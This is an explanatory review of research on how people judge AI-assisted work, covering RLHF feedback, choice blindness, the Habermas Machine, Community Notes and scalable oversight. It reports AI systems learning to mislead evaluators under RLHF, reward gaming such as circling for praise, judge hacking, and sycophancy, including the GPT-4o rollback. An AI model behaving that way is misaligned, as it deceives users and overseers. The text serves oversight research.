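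On a question of fact, a shift like this would show up as lower accuracy, but opinions have no correct answer to check against. A writer judges whether an essay says what they think by comparing it with their current opinion, which the assistant helped to form. The essay passes because the writer's opinion has moved towards it. An outsider might not notice a problem either, since the essay matches what its author now thinks.

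*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues) reports two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing moved their attitudes more than similar suggestions that they only read as fixed text. Some of the shift may be reasonable, because the assistant may have raised good points that the writers had not considered, but exposure to the arguments can't explain all of it. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and telling them so, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence.

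It is discouraging that the warnings failed, because they are the easiest protection to provide. Writers could instead write down their view before opening the assistant, then compare it with the finished text. This would at least show them any change in their view, though they would still have to decide whether it was justified.

### Would an outsider judge the same work differently?

In the origami experiment, makers valued their work at $0.23, while outsiders valued the same objects at $0.05. There is no comparable result for AI-assisted work. Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate texts and found broadly similar quality with and without AI, but they measured the writers' sense of ownership, not how the writers rated the quality. Fernandes and colleagues found that ChatGPT users overestimated their test scores by about as much as unaided people did, which suggests that sharing the work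 with an AI made them neither harsher nor more lenient. However, they compared these estimates with an answer key, and an outsider might have been just as optimistic about the same answers.

In a direct test, a stranger and the person who wrote a text with an AI would both mark its faults. Researchers would have to plant some errors in the text and count both the errors each person finds and the sound passages each wrongly rejects, because a difference in overall ratings wouldn't show who is wrong. The writer knows what they meant to say, so they may see a distortion that a stranger would miss, but they may also fill in a missing step without noticing.

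## What happens when a system learns from the person who judges it?

Someone who trains an AI system by giving feedback changes the system they then have to judge, whereas someone who edits an AI's draft changes only the draft. The trainer's standards may shift as the system improves, and the system may learn to produce outputs the trainer approves of without getting better at the task.

Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from people judging an AI's work rather than work they helped to make. The exception comes from a chatbot whose users rated its replies to their own questions.

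### People reward improvement

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants scored the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) through 0 (doing nothing) to 50 (reward).

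The scores had no effect, because the researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. For two runs it behaved as described, and in the third run every dog took the detour. All participants therefore scored the same first step in that run:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean score for the step | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

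People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the others tended to punish it. MacGlashan and colleagues call this *policy-dependent feedback*, meaning that the score depends on both how the learner usually behaves and what it has just done.

Reinforcement learning already had a quantity with this property, the *advantage function*:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Q(s,a) is the expected reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the policy. V(s) is the average of Q over all the actions the policy might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is therefore how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that situation.

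Suppose a system can choose between three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. The table shows their advantages for a policy that almost always picks the worst action, one that picks at random, and one that almost always picks the best:

| Chance of picking the worst, middle and best action | V | A of the worst | A of the middle | A of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.15 | −0.15 | +4.85 | +9.85 |
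| One third each | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 9.85 | −9.85 | −4.85 | +0.15 |

The middle action is always worth 5, but its advantage falls from about +5 to about −5 as the policy improves. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers similarly reward a clumsy first attempt and later punish the same behaviour. The best action's advantage also shrinks almost to zero once the policy has adopted it, much as trainers stop praising a dog for what it now does every time.

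The dog experiment fits this only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet people gave it −18.3 on average. They should also have been harshest on the dog that had got worse, but its average was −10.8, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. People seem to have compared the step both with the dog's past behaviour and with the ideal route. Still, the result shows that one person can give a score of 10 and another −18 to exactly the same behaviour.

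This may also affect people who work on a text with an AI, though none of these experiments tested that. An author may approve a fifth draft because it is much better than the fourth, even if it is still poor.

### How a system can learn from moving scores

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for such feedback, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and π(s,a) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. After each action, the trainer gives a score f, and COACH changes θ by

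Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s,a) makes the action more likely. A positive score moves θ that way, a negative score moves it the opposite way, and a score of zero leaves it unchanged. The constant α sets the step size. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for trainers scoring common actions more often than rare ones.

Standard "actor-critic" algorithms use almost the same rule, but a second component, the critic, estimates the advantage. COACH replaces that estimate with the person's score. If people's scores match the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning that no small change would improve it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a convergence result for a variant of COACH under the same kind of feedback. The scores can be crude; the version in *Deep Reinforcement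 Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) accepts only −1, 0 and 1.

Human trainers also react late, typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. By then, a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds has moved on to something else, so MacGlashan and colleagues applied each score to what their robot had been doing six decisions earlier. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. But one of the researchers trained it, so this is weak evidence of how well ordinary users would manage.

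### What breaks when a system reads the scores as fixed

Suppose a developer logs the scores in the three-action example. Early on, the trainer gives the middle action +4.85 because it beats what the system usually does. Much later, when the system nearly always picks the best action, the trainer gives the best action +0.15. A system that treats both scores as measures of how good the actions are will rate the middle action far above the best one.

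MacGlashan and colleagues produced a failure of this kind with TAMER, an older algorithm that treats people's scores as examples of a fixed reward for each action. They wanted a robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many quick rewards for staying near the ball, then trained it to move towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

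A system can also fail by maximising the total praise it receives. In a simulated grid, the researchers gave Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises total reward, one point of praise for every correct step and five for reaching the goal. It performed badly because going round in circles could yield more praise than finishing.

When the simulated trainer's scores instead equalled the advantage, COACH learned fastest. After 100 attempts at the task, TAMER had made no progress in 29% of runs, and Q-learning was still doing badly in 14%. These scores suited COACH by design, though. When the trainer gave points only for reaching the goal and took them away for forbidden squares, Q-learning did best, and COACH did poorly until the researchers let each score affect earlier decisions too.

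A system therefore can't safely interpret all human feedback the same way. In a survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note that the kind of feedback people give may vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can change it. They suggest building systems that identify which kind they are receiving.

The comparisons that developers usually collect for RLHF avoid part of the problem. If someone judges two replies to the same prompt against the same expectations, V(s) cancels out:

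[Q(s,a₁) − V(s)] − [Q(s,a₂) − V(s)] = Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂).

When evaluators compare two replies, they pick the better one whether they expected a good answer or a bad one. Their expectations can affect a thumbs-up on a single reply, because it may mean only that the reply was better than usual.

### Would people notice if someone reversed their choice?

Comparisons are only useful for training if people's choices are reasonably stable. One reason to doubt that they are is *choice blindness*, where people fail to notice that someone has switched what they chose for something else. In the original experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly switched some of the choices. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

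Wu (2026), in the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people report a swap when they are shown a reply they rejected as if they had chosen it, using the kind of judgements used in RLHF. Fifty online workers each saw 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the pairs, they were shown one reply, told they had selected it, and asked to explain why. For four of these ten pairs, it was the reply they had rejected. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

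One participant picked a reply explaining that people call Lucifer the "morning star" because of the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Such clear cases were a minority. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant's explanation showed | Share of the 200 swaps |
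|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 9% |
| Described the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped reply | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice. They may have remembered that choice without reading the text closely, or noticed something odd and said nothing. Nine participants who had reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% measures how often people didn't object, which may be more often than they were fooled.

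The sample is also small, and the 200 swaps are not 200 independent tests, because 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. More importantly, the experimenter swapped people's choices after they had made them, which annotation platforms don't normally do, so the result can't be used to estimate how many labels in real training data are wrong. It mainly suggests that asking evaluators to explain or confirm their earlier verdicts is a weak check on those verdicts. Participants' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is a more direct sign of instability.

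### How much damage do wrong labels do?

Wu then trained reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. The smaller of his two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons with 10% of the labels reversed, and 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse replies shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

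The usual reward-model formula helps to explain why accuracy holds up. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, and someone reverses a share s of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

If p is 0.9 and s is 0.16, this comes to about 0.77. A still scores higher, but the score gap that fits the labels, ln(p/(1 − p)), drops from 2.2 to about 1.2. As long as s is below one half, random reversals shrink the gap without changing which reply scores higher.

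A smaller gap does no harm if developers use the model only to pick the highest-scoring reply, since that depends only on the order. With limited data, however, random errors also disturb the order. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked about 20% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. These changes partly cancelled out in the accuracy figure because some corrected wrong rankings.

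When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest score gaps, the signal stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, reversing the wide-gap labels changed 23% of verdicts, while reversing the narrow-gap labels changed 40%, almost as many as training on pure noise did.

Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns most from close calls. During training, a correctly labelled pair pushes the scores apart in proportion to 1 − 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the current gap between them. That factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the gap is 3, so the model soon learns little from the obvious pairs.

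This can't be the whole explanation, because a reversed label on an obvious pair produces an even bigger push (0.95), in the wrong direction. Perhaps obviously bad replies have several faults, so the model can still learn about each fault from the remaining correct labels, while a subtle difference appears in few other pairs. Wu did not test either idea.

Wu found that language models he used as judges were more likely to accept a false statement about which reply they had chosen when their preference had been weak. He didn't show this in people, though it is plausible. If people are also most easily confused about close calls, their errors will occur in the cases where errors do the most damage.

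### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Evaluators' errors become more dangerous when a system trains on them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They used two small language models that are now long obsolete. One answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs.

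The question-answering model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The programming model earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest of the available tests, because the evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

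The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage as they did so. Those judging programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

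| What the model learned from | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy programming tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved more of the outputs, although the models were hardly more accurate. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers themselves had become harder to spot. In the first setting, the share of errors that evaluators caught (d in the deference test) fell from 59% to 35%, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

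Laziness doesn't explain the decline, since people took all three minutes for the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds, up from 540). After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that people struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all those tests. The programming result comes from only ten evaluators and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

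### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented this as a side effect of ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it but could still reward a convincing argument.

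Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, but used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little but didn't get worse, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They did not rerun the other question-answering setting or the tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect.

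Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They wrote that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This situation is reasonable to study, but their paper had not mentioned it.

The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF has this effect, but not the measurements of the evaluators, who really did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The two experiments also fit together. When the model and its reward model could both see the evidence, training improved accuracy, and when neither could, training improved only the arguments. The effect is therefore most likely where people can't check the work, which is exactly where they most need help. (AI debaters that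 train to win a judge's vote can learn to exploit the judge's errors in a similar way, which is known as *judge hacking*.)

### How a mild taste for agreement becomes sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Wu measured a simple form of it in 13 language models acting as judges. After a model picked the better of two replies, he told it, without giving reasons, that he thought the other was much better and that it should reconsider. The typical model changed its verdict about 91% of the time.

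RLHF can produce such behaviour from a small bias. If agreeing with the user raises a reply's score by 0.5, the reward-model formula implies that people would choose the agreeable reply over an equally good one about 62% of the time. Training usually penalises moving away from the starting policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If β is the strength of this penalty, the policy that best balances score and penalty multiplies the original odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/β). When β is 0.1, the odds rise 148-fold, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree more than 99% of the time. When β is 0.5, it would agree 73% of the time. Actual training stops short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how a system can become far more one-sided than the people who trained it.

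### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back on 28 April because the model had become too sycophantic. The company explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

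The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain.

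These users were closer to co-authors than anyone else in this section, because they rated replies to their own questions, often about their own ideas. Someone who shows a chatbot their business plan has a personal reason to like a favourable answer that a paid evaluator reading the same conversation lacks. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish users from paid evaluators. They accept that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people, but doubt that we can learn much from Wen's experiment about training on paid evaluators' verdicts.

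OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. The new model did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but none of the evaluations that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite their impressions because the numbers were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

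The testers and the users may both have judged accurately, because they were judging different things. A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating one reply, and one encouraging reply may be good. The fault was that the model gave encouraging replies to nearly everyone about nearly everything. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over behavioural problems even when its other measurements looked good.

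## How do groups judge a statement that an AI wrote from their own views?

The ChatGPT users in the GPT-4o case each rated replies to their own questions. An AI can also write one text for several people, based on what each has told it, and then ask them all whether they accept it. Google DeepMind built a system that does this, the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The statements drew on participants' own opinions and critiques, so this is one of the few large studies in which people judge an output they helped to make together.

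### From five opinions to one statement

Participants worked in groups of about five on public policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion, and the system turned the opinions into several group statements. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and how good its argument was, then ranked the statements. Everyone wrote a critique of the winner, and the system used the critiques to draft revised statements, which participants also rated and ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised winner. Each question took about 15 minutes. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they never spoke to each other.

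The system simulated an election before participants saw any statement. One language model drafted 16 candidate statements. A reward model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the candidates. The system combined these predictions using the *Schulze method*, which compares candidates two at a time. If one candidate beats every other by a majority, it wins.

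Suppose statement A supports lowering the voting age, B opposes it, and C supports lowering it for local elections only. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Group members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | A | C | B |
| Two members | B | C | A |
| One member | C | A | B |

C has the fewest first choices, but it beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it wins. Sometimes no candidate beats all the others, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories from one candidate to another, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. The winner is the candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Similar drafts don't split the vote, which is useful when one model writes all 16.

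Everyone's ranking counts equally, however strongly they feel. The method often selects a compromise, but it doesn't distinguish a good compromise from an empty one. If C were only a statement that young people's views matter, and members ranked it the same way, it would still win.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing the statement their group preferred. Participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, with no critique round, and preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), and length affected the ratings, but participants still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

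A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the mediators were not professionals. Still, the result shows that the system could match ordinary people at the task, and it took seconds while they took several minutes.

Another 155 people, who had not contributed opinions, judged the statements. They rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary, though, lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities that outsiders rated higher. The closest finding is that outsiders thought the AI's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion.

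### What the critiques added

In three further experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into it, the researchers had 245 new participants write critiques and then judge statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on the critiques. Everyone had made the same effort, so effort alone can't explain the preference.

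Participants may still have liked seeing their own point adopted, whether or not it improved the statement. Researchers could test this by leaving out one member's critique and checking whether that member still prefers the revision.

The critiques also gave the minority more influence over the group statement. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each text on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced the statement. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had 29% of the weight in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the original statement appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it, and those critiques pull the revision towards the minority's position.

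This measure is rough, because a text's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own position. It also captures which side a statement leans towards, so a revision could move towards the minority's conclusion and still leave out the minority's reasons.

### People moved towards the statement

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other. A group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. In the three main experiments, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

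In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged when groups had preferred the human mediator's statement to the AI's, so the benefit may come from having any mediator, human or AI, draft a shared statement.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change.

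These shifts make it harder to interpret people's approval. In two-thirds of the rounds in the first main experiment, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had originally written. They may have learned something from the other members, but they were judging the text by a view that the process may have changed, as in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on opinionated writing assistants. Tessler and colleagues checked whether slanted statements had caused the shifts in the assembly and found no significant relationship. This is evidence against a simple political bias, though their measure would not detect a statement that persuades through its choice of arguments.

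### What endorsement can show

When members endorse a statement, that is good evidence that they find it acceptable, but not that it is true. The system doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. If all five members believe the same false figure about the cost of the health service, they may endorse a statement that repeats it. A more accurate reward model wouldn't correct the error, because it would only get better at predicting their endorsement.

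A statement can also win support by being vague. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The outside judges' ratings suggest that this was not a serious problem in small groups, but the ratings only show that the AI's statements were more informative than those of amateur mediators. A stricter test would give outsiders a statement and several concrete proposals, and ask which proposals the group would accept, because outsiders would have to guess if the statement were vague.

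Members of larger groups also have more trouble checking whether the AI invented some of the views it reports. In a group of 1,000, hardly anyone can read the other 999 opinions.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Several critics object to the system's purpose. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions the nature of an agreement that an AI generates. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe as arguing that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Habermas told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in April 2025 that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025).

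Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role. Participants supply all the opinions and can reject the result, but they never have to respond to one another.

The 2024 paper anticipated part of this criticism, saying that a group statement can include a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. The 2026 paper takes a similar position, though it does not mention Volpe or Palomo Hernández. Tessler and colleagues write that common ground can mean agreeing on what the group disagrees about, and that the AI's statements are proposals for people to revise or reject. They accept that working without direct contact may sacrifice trust and empathy, though it may also make people more candid.

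This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the system must force a consensus. However, the system selects statements by how highly it predicts people will rank them, so a statement that accurately describes a disagreement will win only if people are predicted to prefer it to one that plays the disagreement down.

In a letter to *Science*, *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh argue that the system doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. In a discussion of rent control, for example, it gives a tenant facing eviction no more weight than someone the decision will hardly affect. The 2026 paper notes that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices. They could also factor in how strong people's preferences are, but this would reward anyone who exaggerates. Independent evidence of who has most to lose would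 avoid that problem, but somebody would have to decide what evidence counts.

Participants might also misrepresent their views under the existing rule. Critiques give the minority extra influence, so a member who understands this could exaggerate their objections. People in the experiments had little reason to do so because no real decision depended on the result. Tessler and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real.

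### Community Notes: ratings from people who usually disagree

The social media platform X already uses people's ratings to decide which AI-written texts the public sees. Its *Community Notes* add context to potentially misleading posts. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that both people and AI systems write the notes, but that only people rate them. Most raters did not contribute to the note, so they are judging an AI's work rather than a joint output.

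A note needs support from people who have usually disagreed in the past. The scoring algorithm models the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the overall average, and i_u reflects how generous the user is. The product f_u · f_n measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint, which in practice mostly means their politics. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness score, and X shows the note if this score is high enough.

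Suppose that μ is 0.5, all users are equally generous (i_u = 0), and f_u is +1 for right-wing users and −1 for left-wing users. Eight right-wing users rate a note helpful (1) and two left-wing users rate it unhelpful (0). The average rating is 0.8, but the note's helpfulness score is 0 because the political term explains the whole pattern (f_n = 0.5). If a second note averages 0.8 on each side, its f_n is 0 and its helpfulness score is 0.3. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

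This protects against one-sided notes, but both sides can still accept the same mistake. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI trained on these ratings learns to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate. They also think such training could make notes bland, and that too many AI notes could overwhelm the raters.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage shrank towards both political extremes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they rated both the same 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human note 13.2%.

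Even so, X gave "helpful" status to only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually appeared later and collected fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

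Raters could also tick reasons for their verdicts. They ticked good sources and neutral language more often for AI notes than for human ones. But among ratings below "helpful", they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%) and unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%). They often called an AI note unnecessary because it treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from sourcing and tone, though raters' opinions can't show which notes were more accurate.

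### When critics don't come back

In February 2026, X introduced *Collaborative Notes*, which are closer to the Habermas Machine. X's language model Grok drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised sources, but only 1.2% of those that expressed value judgements.

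Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, and De and colleagues credit the human feedback. But some of the improvement may be due to chance. The system is more likely to replace a draft that people rated unhelpful, and if that draft scored badly partly through bad luck, the next version will tend to score better even if nothing important has changed. De and colleagues found that low-scoring drafts improved most, which fits either explanation. The Habermas Machine study included a version of the system that revised without seeing the critiques, but De and colleagues had no such comparison.

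Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached "helpful" status and were shown to the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. This doesn't show that collaboration makes notes worse, because 76.5% of the posts with Collaborative Notes had no other kind of note and may have been harder to write about. Collaborative Notes also had fewer raters, with a median of five versus 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes.

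In the Habermas Machine experiments, the people who wrote the critiques also judged the revision, so they could say whether it had dealt with their objections. On X, only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and most of the people who judge a revision never saw the first draft. De and colleagues suggest notifying earlier raters when a new version appears, and using the ratings of those who return to estimate how the other earlier raters would have changed theirs.

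## Can people catch errors in answers too hard for them to check?

People who rate Community Notes can often check a doubtful claim by opening the source. Someone who asks an AI about contract law or surgery may not be able to check the answer, because they lack the knowledge to follow its reasoning. This is the central problem of scalable oversight, and it is difficult to study because researchers can't tell whether an evaluator judged well unless someone in the experiment knows the right answer.

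*Sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, gets around this problem by using tasks that experts can do but that neither the model nor the unaided evaluators can do reliably. The model's knowledge falls between the evaluators' and the experts'. The evaluators try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts check the answers at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound advice from a model trained on both medical research and uninformed posts about medicine, and doctors then check the advice. Researchers can keep changing the method until the doctors find nothing to correct, hoping the method will still work on questions no expert can check.

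### A chatbot and a person beat either alone

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic, using questions with known answers instead of experts. Participants questioned a chatbot, now long obsolete, before answering each four-choice question, so their answers were joint outputs. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

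| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined votes, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat its best score by about ten points on both tasks. On the exam questions, they reported asking the model for individual facts before asking for an answer, or clearing the conversation and asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question to see whether its answers conflicted. On the stories, they reported asking for a quotation and looking it up.

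Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out the best one in each group. These two people had scored 84% and 89% without help. The researchers excluded them because someone who outperforms the model doesn't fit the design, but this also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which can't happen when nobody knows it. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

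The model also made people more confident, and on MMLU somewhat too confident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Did they catch the model's errors?

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that longer conversations tended to come with worse answers on MMLU. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. They were most accurate on questions where they sent none. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model (3.6 messages for right answers, 5.8 for wrong ones).

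Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching an error. Suppose that participants either know an answer or guess among the four choices. To score 57.2% unaided, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they keep those and copy the model on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of them, their score is

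0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

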